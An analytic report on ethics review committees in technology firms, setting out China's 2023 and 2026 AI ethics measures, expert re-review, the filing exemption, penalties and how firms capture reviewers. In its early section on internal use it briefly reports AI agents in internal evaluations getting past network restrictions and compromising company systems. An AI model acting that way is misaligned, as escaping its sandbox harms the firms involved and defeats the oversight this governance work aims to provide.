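# Mandated ethics committees inside technology firms and whether they constrain AI research

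## What an ethics committee in a technology firm is, and what counts as constraint

An ethics review committee is a body inside an organisation that must approve, amend or refuse a project on ethical grounds before it goes ahead. US hospitals and universities have had such committees for half a century, to protect the people researchers experiment on. Technology firms adopted the idea in the 2010s and have since applied it to artificial intelligence (AI), where the people at risk are mostly users and bystanders rather than experimental subjects. China requires firms whose AI work raises ethical risks to set up a committee and to send certain high-risk projects to an outside expert panel. Elsewhere, most firms can choose whether to have a committee, although US authorities have required a few to have one.

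It is easier to find out whether a committee exists than whether it changes anything. To constrain AI research, a committee would have to change a training decision (whether to start, continue, change or stop training a model) or a release decision (whether to make a model or product available outside the firm, and on what conditions).

### From proposal to release

A project begins when someone proposes a model and gets staff and computing power for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages that follow. Staff collect and clean data. In pre-training, they feed the data to the model for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model with narrower examples and rewards for good answers, alternating training with testing until it meets their specification. They then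 combine it with other software, such as filters and a chat interface, and deploy it for the firm's own use or for customers and the public. After deployment, they monitor and update it.

A reviewer could step in at any of these points, but a later refusal means discarding more work. Once pre-training is done, the firm gives up months of computing rather than just a plan. After it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it cannot recall them. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, including which evaluations the firm ran and which incidents it classed as minor. A committee that meets only just before a launch has to work with the results of those earlier decisions.

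Internal use is the easiest stage to overlook. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security evaluations got past network restrictions and compromised parts of the company's own systems and another firm's. No release decision was involved. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that public scrutiny often pushes companies to fix products on the market, but nobody outside sees the systems used only internally. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that far less is known about how firms decide on internal deployment than about external releases, and cites researchers who suspect that internal governance of such decisions may be largely absent.

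Even developers that describe their process may not say who takes part in it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework that has three steps, "plan; evaluate and mitigate; and decide", and a centralised review that involves senior decision-makers throughout. The evaluation gave it 25 per cent for disclosure of its governance structure because the framework does not make clear which bodies take part.

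### Four kinds of body

People use "ethics board" for bodies with very different powers. The useful way to compare them is by what happens when the firm wants to go ahead with a project and the reviewers object.

A mandated committee is one that a law, a regulation, a court order or an agreement with an authority requires the firm to have. A firm that ignores the committee may also have to answer to the authority. The leading example is China's 2026 measures, which the website Geopolitechs translated in *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026). They call for a committee that can approve an AI project, send it back for changes or refuse it.

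A board committee with a veto is made up of company directors, who outrank management, so it can halt a launch without the chief executive's consent. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is one example. It is also a mandated committee, because state attorneys general secured its powers by agreement.

An internal review office is made up of employees. Management decides how much weight its refusals carry and can abolish the office. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, give the example of DeepMind's Institutional Review Committee, which played a part in the release of AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures.

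An outside advisory board gives opinions that the firm is free to ignore. One example was Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which had eight members and was due to meet four times a year.

An ethics board can have binding powers even if it sits outside the firm. When Schuett and colleagues surveyed the field in 2023, the only board they found with such powers was Meta's Oversight Board, which is external and ruled on Facebook and Instagram posts, not on AI models. An outside board can bind a firm by contract, but they point out that the worst legal consequence of disobedience is a claim for breach. They think it is very difficult, if not impossible, to make an internal board's decisions legally binding. Such a board has to rely on good relations with management or the directors, or on publicity, resignations and the anger of staff.

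### From medical research to AI

All these bodies draw partly on the institutional review board (IRB), the US form of ethics committee for research on human subjects. From 1932 the US Public Health Service followed hundreds of African American men at Tuskegee, some of them with syphilis, to record the course of the disease. Penicillin was the standard treatment by 1943, but the researchers did not offer it to the men with syphilis until a press report exposed the study in 1972. Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974, as its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), recounts in *Institutional Review Boards* (2023). The Act required institutions applying for federal health funding for research on human subjects to establish a review board. Researchers generally need the board's approval before they begin.

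The duty applies to research that uses federal money or involves federally regulated products such as drugs, so it largely doesn't cover a technology firm that experiments on its own users at its own expense. This gap drew public attention in 2014, when Facebook and academic co-authors published an experiment that had altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users to see whether moods spread from one to another. In the trade press, *IRB Collaborations With Tech Companies Could Mean What to the IRB?* (2017) still treated the episode as a warning to IRBs.

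Firms and academics looked for an alternative to IRBs that would suit industry better. Gray (2015), in *Beyond IRBs*, reported on a workshop of over 60 researchers from industry and academia, where the opening speaker asked how to give private companies a reason to take part and what to learn from criticisms of IRBs. Molly Jackman and Lauri Kanerva of Facebook then described the company's review process in a law journal. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, announced the article under the title *W&L Law Review Publishes First-ever Disclosure of Facebook Internal Review Process*, which suggests that outsiders had known little about the process.

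In China, too, some companies set up ethics committees before the state required them. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a study by the German research institute MERICS, found that few Chinese firms had turned their ethics codes into procedures. One exception was Megvii, a facial recognition company whose AI ethics committee was supposed to make recommendations to the board. But one of the committee's listed members said he had never joined, and MERICS could not tell what, if anything, the committee had changed.

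On 28 July 2021, the Chinese Ministry of Science and Technology released a draft for comment, *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2021). Under the draft, most employers were to set up ethics committees "according to the actual circumstances", but institutions working in the life sciences, medicine or AI "shall establish" one. An organisation that could not meet the conditions was to commission another organisation's committee. The draft also gave universities, hospitals and companies the main responsibility for investigating their own violations. In *China’s New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn’t Be Ignored*, Sheehan (2022) judged this the lightest of three approaches then competing within the Chinese government. He wrote that the ministry was relying on companies to supervise themselves while the rest of the government grew more hands-on,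 which could undermine the ministry's efforts. The final version, the CCP Central Committee and State Council's *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2022), came out in March 2022 and stayed close to the draft.

### Independence and capture

The ministry's draft told employers to provide the conditions for their committees "to work independently". Independence means that the firm does not control the reviewers' appointment, pay, access to information or removal, and a committee can be independent in some of these respects but not others. Schuett and colleagues note that employees learn what is going on more easily than outsiders because they know the people and the habits of the place. But senior management can disband an internal board when it likes, and its members have little protection compared with outsiders if they favour unwelcome measures.

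The same authors would have a company use a formation committee to choose the first members, then let the board choose its own later members. They would also bar dismissing members over the substance of a decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues borrow a stricter standard from NASA, where a separate team, under separate managers and with a separate budget, checks software whose failure could kill astronauts. Their own test is to ask "who can fire the supervisor, and who pays the pension".

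Capture is the process by which reviewers come to serve the interests of those they review, and it can happen without bribery or bad faith. Commercial IRBs, which review medical studies for a fee, have faced this problem for decades. Rosenfeld, a former chief executive of one, told the trade journalist Sue Coons that the industry had faced real doubt from the start because sponsors and scientists, not research participants, paid for the reviews. He thought the board members were well-intentioned, but they followed procedures and standards that the companies had set, and the companies also decided how much authority the boards had.

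A firm can gradually capture a committee that was independent at first, so a sound charter is weak evidence that a committee is still independent after a decade. An independent committee may also lack power. Even if its members are all outsiders whom the firm can neither pay nor dismiss, nobody may read its opinions.

### What counts as constraint

An ethics committee constrains research when its review leads the firm to make a different training or release decision than it would have made otherwise. Nobody can observe the decision the firm would have made without the review.

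An ethics committee constrains a firm if the firm acts differently than it would with no committee. Suppose a firm plans to release a model that clones voices, its committee asks for a watermark in the audio, and the firm adds one. If the product team already meant to add it, or a regulator was about to demand it, the committee has constrained nothing, although its minutes show a condition proposed and met. If engineers instead drop the model at the sketch stage because they expect the committee to refuse it, the committee has constrained the firm in a way that leaves no record in its files. Comparing the firm only with itself on a day when the committee failed to meet would miss this second case, because the engineers would still expect a refusal.

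Five levels help to sort the evidence, from the weakest to the strongest:

1. **The committee exists.** The firm has named members and given them a charter. On the public record, Megvii's committee had reached this level and no other.
2. **It is consulted before the decision.** Reviewers see the project while the matter is still open. A committee that first hears of a model after pre-training can be in time for the release decision and too late for the training decision.
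3. **It changes conditions.** The project goes ahead on different terms, for instance with some data removed, with more testing or with fewer users at first.
4. **It stops or delays a project.**
5. **The stop holds when it is costly to the firm.** Revenue, a large training bill or a lead over a competitor is at stake, and management does not overrule the committee, route the project around it or dissolve it.

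A committee must exist and be consulted before it can constrain research, but constraint can begin only once it changes the conditions under which the research proceeds. Refusing work the firm wanted is a separate, top level because a firm loses little by accepting a refusal of something it hardly wanted. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly call a power to stop work that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact".

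The levels rank the strength of the evidence, not the quality of a committee. A committee that reshapes fifty projects early may do more good than one that blocks a single project late. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider the most informative figure to be the number of decisions changed after a challenge, before a stop was needed.

### Why the evidence is hard to read

Secrecy is the most obvious obstacle to judging a committee from outside. A committee's files contain the firm's unreleased plans, so the firm has a legitimate reason to keep them closed, but outsiders cannot tell whether that is the real reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that some non-disclosure protects trade secrets, but adds that the public and policymakers know little about how developers build, evaluate and deploy most advanced models, especially those used internally.

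Even if firms published how many projects their ethics committees refuse, the counts would not show how much the committees constrain research. Suppose a committee reviews 100 projects in a year and refuses two. If teams had shelved another 30 because they expected a refusal, the committee stopped 32 projects out of 130, about a quarter. If teams had shelved none, and the two refused projects were about to lose their budgets anyway, it stopped none. A committee that never refuses a project may be idle, or it may deter teams from submitting anything it would refuse. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that frequent intervention can mean either that reviewers are vigilant or that weak controls earlier on let too much through.

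The committee decisions that become public are a skewed sample. Firms publicise launches they held back for safety, while staff who resign in protest publicise launches that went ahead. Hardly anyone has a motive to describe a routine case in which a committee asked for another test and got it.

AI conferences let reviewers flag a paper on ethical grounds. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) followed flagged papers that one major conference had rejected or whose authors had withdrawn them. They matched 446 of these to later public versions and compared each version with the original complaint. In 217 cases the authors had changed nothing relevant, and in 153 they had mainly changed the wording. Only 76 papers, or 17 per cent, had changes to the methods or procedures at issue.

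That 17 per cent does not measure constraint. It could be too high, because some of those authors might have changed their methods for other reasons, or too low, because others may have abandoned a project over the flag, leaving no second version to compare. Conference reviewers also have no further say over a paper once they reject it, whereas a company committee can refuse again. The study's reading of 25 full review histories is perhaps more useful. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, and some of those concessions were missing from the later versions. A condition that a firm accepts to win approval could lapse in the same way unless someone checks that the firm is meeting it.

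Medicine has not solved the problem either. Almost fifty years after the 1974 Act, GAO found that the two federal agencies that oversee IRBs had never assessed how well the boards protect people. It noted that evaluation was difficult, partly because there were no validated measures and partly because IRBs are only one of several safeguards.

The evidence on technology firms is therefore indirect and comes from several kinds of sources. Legal texts and theory show what a committee may do and what incentives it faces, while tests of IRBs show how reviewers behave when someone can check their answers. Surveys and registers show how many committees exist, and interviews show how insiders experience them. Company case records contain the few examples of decisions to stop work that were upheld or reversed under pressure.

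## What China's rules require, step by step

China's system of ethics review rests on three documents, each more specific than the last. The CCP Central Committee and State Council set the policy in their 2022 Opinions. Besides the duty to have a committee, the Opinions called for an official list of research with high ethical risk and for outside experts to check committees' judgments of such research. The Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies then issued the 2023 Measures, a single procedure for all branches of science that took effect on 1 December 2023. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, published an English translation as *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025).

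Rules specific to AI came later. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) published a draft on 7 August 2025 for comment until 22 September, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. The final measures are dated 20 March 2026. MIIT and nine other departments published them on 2 April, according to *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* by SESEC, a European standards project.

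The AI measures apply alongside the 2023 Measures, which still govern the membership of committees and the make-up of expert panels. Under Article 35, the 2023 Measures also apply to anything the AI measures don't cover. A firm has to read both to know what its committee can do.

### Changes between the draft and the final AI measures

CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026) translates the August 2025 draft, which allows an article-by-article comparison with the final version. Most of the changes made the rules stricter. The draft required only organisations "with the necessary prerequisites" to set up a committee, so a firm could have argued that it lacked the means. The final Article 9 ties the duty to the 2023 Measures, which base it on what the firm researches.

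The draft also let the authorities assign expert re-review (the second review, by an outside panel) to a service centre, an outside body that firms can commission to do their ethics review. The draft did not stop a centre from re-reviewing a project it had approved. Article 11 of the final text forbids a centre to do both for the same activity. The ministries also made privacy a separate review criterion and named four laws as the basis for penalties, where the draft had named one.

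One change, however, weakened the rules. The draft told applicants to assess the risks from "the intended use, misuse, and abuse" of their technology, while the final text mentions only the risks of its expected application. The omission matters for general-purpose models because much of the worry about them concerns what other people might do with them. A committee can still ask about misuse, but the project team doesn't have to raise it.

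### Who needs a committee, and who sits on it

It is unclear which firms must have a committee. In CSET's translation of the 2022 Opinions, the duty falls on organisations that work in life sciences, medicine or AI "or" whose research involves ethically sensitive areas. CSET's translation of the 2023 Measures has "and" instead, so an AI firm whose research is not sensitive would not need a committee. The 2023 Measures do not define a sensitive area. When they came out, lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun told clients only that they might need a committee, in a note titled "Firms may need to set up their own ethics committees" (顾, 尤 and colleagues, 2023, *企业或需自设伦理委员会*). Geopolitechs reads the 2026 text as covering all companies engaged in AI development, but its Article 9 refers back to the 2023 wording, so the uncertainty remains.

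Whether a project needs review depends on Article 2 of the AI measures, which covers research and development within China that may raise ethical risks for human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. The article sets no threshold for firm size or computing power. Because it covers research and development as well as products, it also applies, at least on paper, to a model that a firm trains for its own use.

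A committee needs at least seven members. Under Article 7 of the 2023 Measures, they must include scientific peers, people with backgrounds in ethics and law, both men and women, and people from other organisations. Terms last up to five years and members can serve again. For AI, the committee must also have experts in AI technology and its applications.

The rules set no minimum number of outsiders, but that number affects whether outsiders can block an approval. At least five members must attend a meeting, and two-thirds of those present must back a decision. If five attend, approval takes four votes, so any two members can block it. If all seven attend, approval takes five votes, so a committee with two outsiders could approve a project over the objections of both.

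An AI committee may be able to hold a valid meeting with five employees and no outside members, as long as the five have the right mix of expertise. Under the 2023 Measures, the five who attend must come from the different categories in Article 7, one of which is members from other organisations. The AI measures refer instead to their own Article 10, which lists only professional backgrounds.

### From application to decision

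The person in charge of a project applies to the firm's committee, or to a service centre if the firm has no committee or its committee is unable to do the review. The application includes a project plan covering the aims, staff, funding, algorithms, data sources, testing methods, expected product and intended users. It also includes a risk assessment, plans for monitoring and emergencies, and a signed promise to follow the rules on ethics and research integrity.

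The committee is supposed to see all this before the work begins. Article 47 of the 2023 Measures makes it a violation to carry out an activity without the required approval. So if a firm follows the rules, its committee can influence the decision to train a model as well as the decision to release it.

Reviewers focus on six matters, which Article 15 of the AI measures puts mostly as questions:

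- Human well-being: whether the work has scientific and social value, and whether its benefits justify its risks.
- Fairness: whether the team chose its training data and designed its system reasonably, and whether it took steps against discrimination and "algorithmic exploitation". Geopolitechs connects this last phrase with ride-hailing and food delivery platforms.
- Control: whether the system copes with extreme conditions and interference, whether users can steer it and intervene, and whether there are plans for monitoring and emergencies.
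- Transparency: whether the firm reasonably discloses what the system is for, how it works and what its risks are.
- Accountability: whether logs record what happened to the data, algorithms and models at each stage, and whether the staff are qualified.
- Privacy: whether the firm does enough to protect private data as it collects, stores and uses them.

Nearly all of these requirements depend on what is reasonable or sufficient. The rules forbid no capabilities, require no tests and set no numerical limits on risk. Two committees could follow them and still reach opposite decisions about the same model. This gives a determined committee a lot of discretion, but it also lets a timid one comply while doing little.

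The committee has 30 days from accepting the application to decide, and can extend this in complex cases. It can also send a project back for changes. The Chinese text, which appears in *清风物语* (2026), a newsletter of the Institute of Physics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences (中国科学院物理研究所), calls this option 修改后再审, "review again after changes". Geopolitechs translates it as "approval after modification", but the project has to come back to the committee, which can then check the changes before anything starts. The two-thirds rule applies to refusals as well as approvals, so a committee that splits three to two has not reached a decision.

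An applicant who objects to a decision has three working days to appeal to the committee that made it. If the grounds are good, the committee must decide again within seven working days. Only the applicant can appeal. A committee member who voted against an approval has no one to appeal to, although Article 46 of the 2023 Measures allows anyone to report a violation to the firm or the authorities.

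The rules also allow two faster procedures. In the simplified procedure, two or more members chosen by the chair review projects whose risks are no greater than those of daily life, small changes to approved plans, and routine follow-ups. If they reach a negative view, have doubts or disagree, the case goes to the full committee, so they cannot reject a case themselves. The emergency procedure normally takes no more than 72 hours, and when expert re-review applies, the committee normally has 36 hours for its own part. The 2023 Measures forbid using an emergency as an excuse to avoid review or lower its standards.

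After approval, the project leader must report changes in risk, and the committee reviews the project again, generally at least once every 12 months. It can suspend or terminate the project at any of these reviews. This is the committee's most expensive power for a firm that has already spent its training budget. None of the texts specifies when a committee must use it.

### Expert re-review

Some projects need a further review by experts after the committee approves them. *《科技伦理审查办法(试行)》的解读与实施思考* (周, 孙 and 周, 2024), an article in a Chinese medical ethics journal, describes this expert re-review as a new model that the 2023 Measures introduced for larger ethical risks.

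The 2023 re-review list has seven items. Four concern biology and medicine: synthesising new species that could greatly affect people or the environment, developing animal embryos with human stem cells in animal wombs, basic research that alters the genes of human germ cells or early embryos, and clinical studies of brain implants for neurological and mental illness. The other three concern AI, and MIIT repeated them almost word for word in the 2026 list. They cover the research and development of:

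1. human–machine integration systems that strongly affect people's behaviour, psychology and emotions, or life and health;
2. algorithm models, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion or guide social consciousness;
3. highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or health.

The list does not include general-purpose models as a category. A model's ability to help someone write malware or design a pathogen does not put it on the list, though its influence on public opinion may. Neither text defines "strongly" or "highly".

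Under Article 5 of the 2023 Measures, the firm's own committee determines whether a project is on the list. This is perhaps the weakest point in the design, because it lets the committee decide whether its own judgement goes to the panel for checking. Firms must register listed projects on a national platform within 30 days of approval and report on them by 31 March each year. If the committee decides that a project is not on the list, the firm does not have to register it, so an official reading the register would have little reason to ask about it.

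Once the committee has passed a listed project, the firm applies for re-review. State-owned enterprises under the central government apply to the relevant ministry, and other firms apply to their provincial authority. The application includes everything the committee received, plus the committee's opinion. The ministry or provincial authority then sets up a panel of at least five experts, drawn from both the relevant technical fields and areas such as ethics and law. Members of the firm's committee cannot sit on the panel for a project the committee reviewed, and panellists must declare any direct interest.

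The panel judges whether the committee's opinion is lawful and reasonable, and can call in committee members and researchers to explain themselves. Article 29 of the 2023 Measures requires the panel to consider the needs of technological development and the state of Chinese science, which gives it a reason to approve a risky but strategically useful project. Two-thirds of all the panel's experts must agree on the panel's opinion, so a panel of five needs four votes even if one member is absent. The panel can only approve or disapprove. It has no stated power to set conditions, although a firm would presumably offer some after a disapproval. The applicant should have an answer within 30 days.

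The firm's committee then makes the final decision "based on" the panel's opinion, but the panel has a veto in practice, because Article 47 makes it a violation to carry out a listed project that has not passed both reviews. Without that article, the phrase "based on" might allow a committee to overrule the panel. Listed projects also get a follow-up review at least every six months, and they must go through both stages again after any major change in their risks.

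Since the panel sees only projects that a committee has approved, it can correct a committee for being too lenient but not for being too strict. That suits the purpose of the rules, but it also means that panel records, if anyone published them, would not include the projects that committees refused.

### The exemption for services that already file

Many AI services in China already go through filing, another form of state control, in which a firm registers an algorithm or a generative AI service with the internet regulator. Article 34 of the 2023 Measures let firms skip re-review where the state already controlled an activity through administrative approval or similar means and made ethics part of that control. The ministries did not want firms to answer to two authorities about the same ethical questions. Article 26 of the AI measures is wider, since it mentions registration and filing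 as well as approval, and it names deep synthesis (services that generate text, voices, images or virtual people), algorithmic recommendation and generative AI services as the areas concerned. MIIT's official explanation, *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), presents the article as effectively reducing the compliance burden on firms.

This could take nearly all public chatbots and recommendation systems out of re-review. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), by three other Han Kun lawyers, explains that recommendation services must file their algorithms if they have "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", and that the same test applies to deep synthesis. This wording is very close to that of the public-opinion item on the re-review list, so a public feed or chatbot that is on the list because it can sway opinion will, almost by definition, also have to file.

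Filing alone is not enough. Ethics must also play a part, and translators disagree about how large a part. Geopolitechs's translation makes compliance with ethical requirements "a condition for approval or regulatory content", while CSET's translation of the same article in the draft has "and" instead of "or". The Chinese uses neither word and separates 审批条件 (conditions for approval) from 监管内容 (regulatory content) with the comma Chinese uses for lists.

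On the "or" reading, the internet regulator would only have to ask about ethics somewhere in the filing. Geopolitechs reports that firms must submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm, which would probably meet that test. On the "and" reading, the regulator would also have to be willing to reject a service on ethical grounds. Lawyers at Han Kun take a fairly strict view in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026): a firm can skip re-review if it has completed its filing and the filing process made ethics a condition of approval. MIIT's stated aim of lightening the burden favours the looser reading. No official text gives the number of services that qualify.

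If the looser reading is correct, re-review would apply mainly to systems that do not have to file, such as models for internal use, and to autonomous systems in places like factories. Outsiders find these projects hardest to see, which is one reason to keep a panel reviewing them. But the largest consumer services would be exempt from re-review.

The exemption also delays the outside check. The re-review list covers research and development, while the filing rules cover services for the public, so a firm that has not yet built its chatbot has nothing to file. If the exemption applies only to firms that have completed a filing, as 段 and colleagues assume, a first product would still need re-review before development. If it applies to whole categories of activity subject to filing, the firm could train the model with only its own committee's approval, and no outsider would look at it before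 launch.

The proof of ethics review that a firm submits with its filing comes from its own committee or from a service centre it has commissioned. Expert re-review exists to test whether that first judgement was sound. If the regulator checks only that the document is there, the exemption lets the firm skip that test by showing that the first review took place.

### How independent the committee is on paper

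Article 9 of the AI measures requires firms to take "effective measures" to let their committees work independently, but doesn't list any. The firm sets up the committee and provides its staff, offices and money. Neither text specifies who appoints the members, what they earn or on what grounds the firm can remove them. Terms can last up to five years, so a firm could appoint members for a year at a time and decline to renew a difficult member.

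The 2023 Measures do offer some protection. Members must give their opinions independently and step aside when they have a conflict of interest, and the committee writes its own charter, which could include rules against dismissal. Article 47 makes it a violation to interfere with or obstruct a review. Article 48 holds members accountable if they falsify materials to help a project through, show favouritism or neglect their duties. A manager would take a legal risk by openly pressuring a committee, but not by simply choosing agreeable members.

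The committee works from what the project leader submits. It may consult advisers who have no direct interest, but they cannot vote. Members may not disclose technical secrets or unpublished information without permission. Schuett and colleagues counted publicity among the few ways an internal board can exert pressure, and this rule largely removes it, except for reports to the authorities.

Service centres are more independent on paper. Local or central authorities set them up within existing organisations and supervise them, and they must have full-time qualified staff. But firms commission the centres that review their projects. A centre can't both review and re-review the same activity, but it could review one project for a firm and re-review another of the firm's projects a month later. MIIT began a pilot of review and services in some provinces in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China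 launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026).

### Penalties

Neither text sets its own fines, and both refer to other laws for penalties. Article 47 of the 2023 Measures lists the violations: getting approval by fraud, carrying out a listed project without both reviews, working without approval or beyond its scope, and obstructing a review. Failing to set up a committee is not named and would come under a final item for other breaches.

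The reason is probably technical. China's Administrative Penalty Law lets ministries set modest fines in formal departmental rules, but not in lower-ranking documents such as these measures. The laws that Article 32 of the AI measures names therefore decide how much a violation costs, and most of them deal with something else:

- The Cybersecurity Law punishes breaches of security duties. An amended version took effect on 1 January 2026 and raised the fines, as Library of Congress' *China* (2026) reports. The legal news site Mondaq gives the new maximum as RMB 10 million, about US$1.5 million.
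- The Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law punish the mishandling of data. Fines under the latter can reach RMB 50 million or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover in serious cases.
- The Law on Progress of Science and Technology covers breaches of research ethics directly. Authorities can order the organisation to put things right, recover public money and confiscate unlawful gains. In serious cases they can also name the offender and bar it from publicly funded research for a time.

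So the large fines are for security and data offences. A firm that skipped its ethics review but handled its data lawfully would be hard to fine under those laws. The research law fits the offence better, but its sanctions work better against universities and state institutes, which depend on public grants. A private company that pays for its own models has less to fear from a ban on public funding. An order to stop the activity would hurt it more, and the 2022 Opinions list this as a possible punishment.

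Under Article 49 of the 2023 Measures, firms are also the first to investigate their own violations, as in the 2021 draft. If the firm itself or its managers are suspected, the case goes to the department above the firm, or to the provincial science authority if there is none.

### A companion chatbot, with and without the exemption

Suppose a private firm wants to build a chatbot that remembers its users, detects their moods and comforts them when they are lonely. Chinese regulators have worried about such products for some time. At the end of 2025, they published a draft regulation on addiction and other psychological harms from AI companions (Singer and Sheehan, 2026). The final version has been in force since 15 July 2026.

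Before training begins, the project leader applies to the firm's committee, stating that the team will train the chatbot on records of emotional conversations and intends it for adults living alone. The risk assessment covers emotional dependence. It does not have to cover fraud in which someone uses the chatbot to imitate a person's dead relative, because nobody expects that use.

The risks go beyond those of daily life, so the full procedure applies. Five of the seven members attend. Three want to approve the plan, while two object to a feature that sends affectionate messages to users who have stopped writing. Three out of five is less than two-thirds, so the approval fails. All five then vote to send the project back. The team drops the feature, and the committee approves the new version. If the team would have kept the feature without the review, the committee has changed the project's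 conditions, which counts as constraint.

The committee must now decide whether the chatbot is on the re-review list. 段 and colleagues think AI that imitates people may well be on it, and that companion robots could fall directly under the item on behaviour and emotions. But that item covers "human–machine integration systems", and a text chatbot on a phone isn't obviously one. *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes the category simply as high-risk activities affecting human behaviour, emotions or health, which would include the chatbot. The committee could reasonably decide either way. If it decides the chatbot isn't on the list, the firm can start training at once.

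If the chatbot is on the list and no exemption applies, the firm sends the file to its provincial authority. A panel of five reviews it, and four must agree. The panel might ask why the committee was satisfied with the firm's tests for dependence, and disapprove if the answer is poor. If both bodies take their full 30 days, the firm waits about two months before it can begin, not counting time spent revising the plan.

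The exemption in Article 26 removes only the expert panel's re-review. The other duties that come with the list still apply.

| Step | Without the exemption | With the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Review by the firm's committee | Yes, within 30 days | Yes, within 30 days |
| Outside panel before development | Yes, within another 30 days | No |
| Registration as a listed project | Yes | Yes |
| Follow-up by the firm's committee | At least every six months | At least every six months |
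| Safety assessment before launch | Yes | Yes |
| Check by app stores before listing | Yes | Yes |

The last two steps come from the companion rules and apply in both cases. As Latham & Watkins explain, the provider must have an internal ethics review system, assess the safety of the service before launch, and send the report to the provincial branch of the internet regulator. It must repeat the assessment and report when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The report's required topics include training data, responses to users in extreme situations, the protection of minors and the elderly, and complaints. The list does not name ethics review, which leaves some doubt about whether the assessment meets the terms of the exemption. Officials review the reports in writing once a year.

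The companion rules are more specific than anything in the ethics measures. They forbid providers from offering virtual partners or family members to minors, inducing emotional dependence, or making it hard for users to leave. They also require a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. App stores must check that a service has completed its safety assessment and filing before listing it. A firm that wants customers will find this check hard to avoid, but may never be challenged for leaving its chatbot off the re-review list.

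But these controls apply to a finished product. Without the panel, nobody outside the firm has to approve the choice of training data or the decision to make a chatbot that people grow attached to. 段 and colleagues advise firms to screen for effects on users' emotions and behaviour at the design stage, rather than treat ethics review as a formality before launch.

The companion rules also carry their own fines, since the ministries issued them as a formal order, No. 21. シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) contains the full text in Japanese. Where no other law sets a penalty, the authorities first warn a provider that breaks the rules or order it to correct the problem, and they may also halt new registrations. If the provider refuses, or the case is serious, they can shut the service down and fine the provider between RMB 10,000 and 100,000. The fine can reach RMB 200,000, about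 US$30,000, if the violation endangers people's lives or health and causes harm, though a shutdown would cost a popular app far more.

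## Why a firm's own committee might or might not bind it

A Chinese firm's ethics committee can formally refuse any project the firm submits, but the firm chooses the members, pays them and prepares the files they read. Most voluntary committees elsewhere are in the same position. Critics of self-review argue that if a firm selects its reviewers, controls what they see, can replace them and loses money when they refuse, the reviewers will refuse only projects that management would have dropped anyway.

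*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) compares AI developers that publish evaluations of their own models to a company auditing its own accounts or a drug maker approving its own drugs, though it grants that many of these evaluations are sophisticated and transparent. But companies do employ internal auditors, and drug makers do run trials of their own products. The law only bars them from making the final judgment. The analogy therefore supports adding an outside check to a committee, but only weakly supports the view that the committee is useless.

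### How a firm can capture its reviewers

The least visible way for a firm to capture its committee is to appoint reviewers who already agree with it, since it then has little need to pressure them. The Chinese rules call for a mix of professions, but a firm can comply by appointing a lawyer, an ethicist and an engineer who all think its products should be released. Still, a firm that wants credit for its committee has to appoint people whom outsiders respect, and those people may resist the firm to protect their own reputations.

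Reviewers can also share the firm's outlook even if nobody chose them for it. *Both eyes open* (2023), a study of incentives for AI regulators, notes that people qualified to regulate an industry often have the training and contacts to work in it, which can lead to group-think about the risks. An outside body that appointed the committee would have to choose from many of the same people. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) would bar auditors from holding a direct financial stake in the companies they assess, but notes that many experts on the most advanced AI own shares in the companies that develop it.

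The firm's control over information may be the hardest problem to fix. Schuett and colleagues point out that a company can withhold facts, delay them or bury them in long documents, and may do so unintentionally. Outside evaluators face the same problem. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of developers limiting access to their models and setting very short deadlines. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with "employee-like" privileges, but there are already disputes over what the evaluators may publish.

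*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists information gaps, rapid innovation and concentrated resources among the conditions that encourage capture. An internal committee has an advantage in closing information gaps because its members can ask colleagues what the project team's file leaves out. But the project team still decides which risks the file raises. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about industry influence on AI policy; 15 named agenda-setting and 9 named the management of information. The study was about government, but a project team that writes the risk assessment has similar power over a committee.

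Career incentives influence reviewers after their appointment. An employee who sits on a committee for a few hours a month spends the rest of the month working for the people whose projects she reviews. The firm does not have to threaten her, because stalling her promotion or letting her term lapse is enough, and it is hard to prove that either was retaliation. Dismissing her openly is riskier, because other members may resign and the press may ask why, so firms have good reason to replace reviewers quietly.

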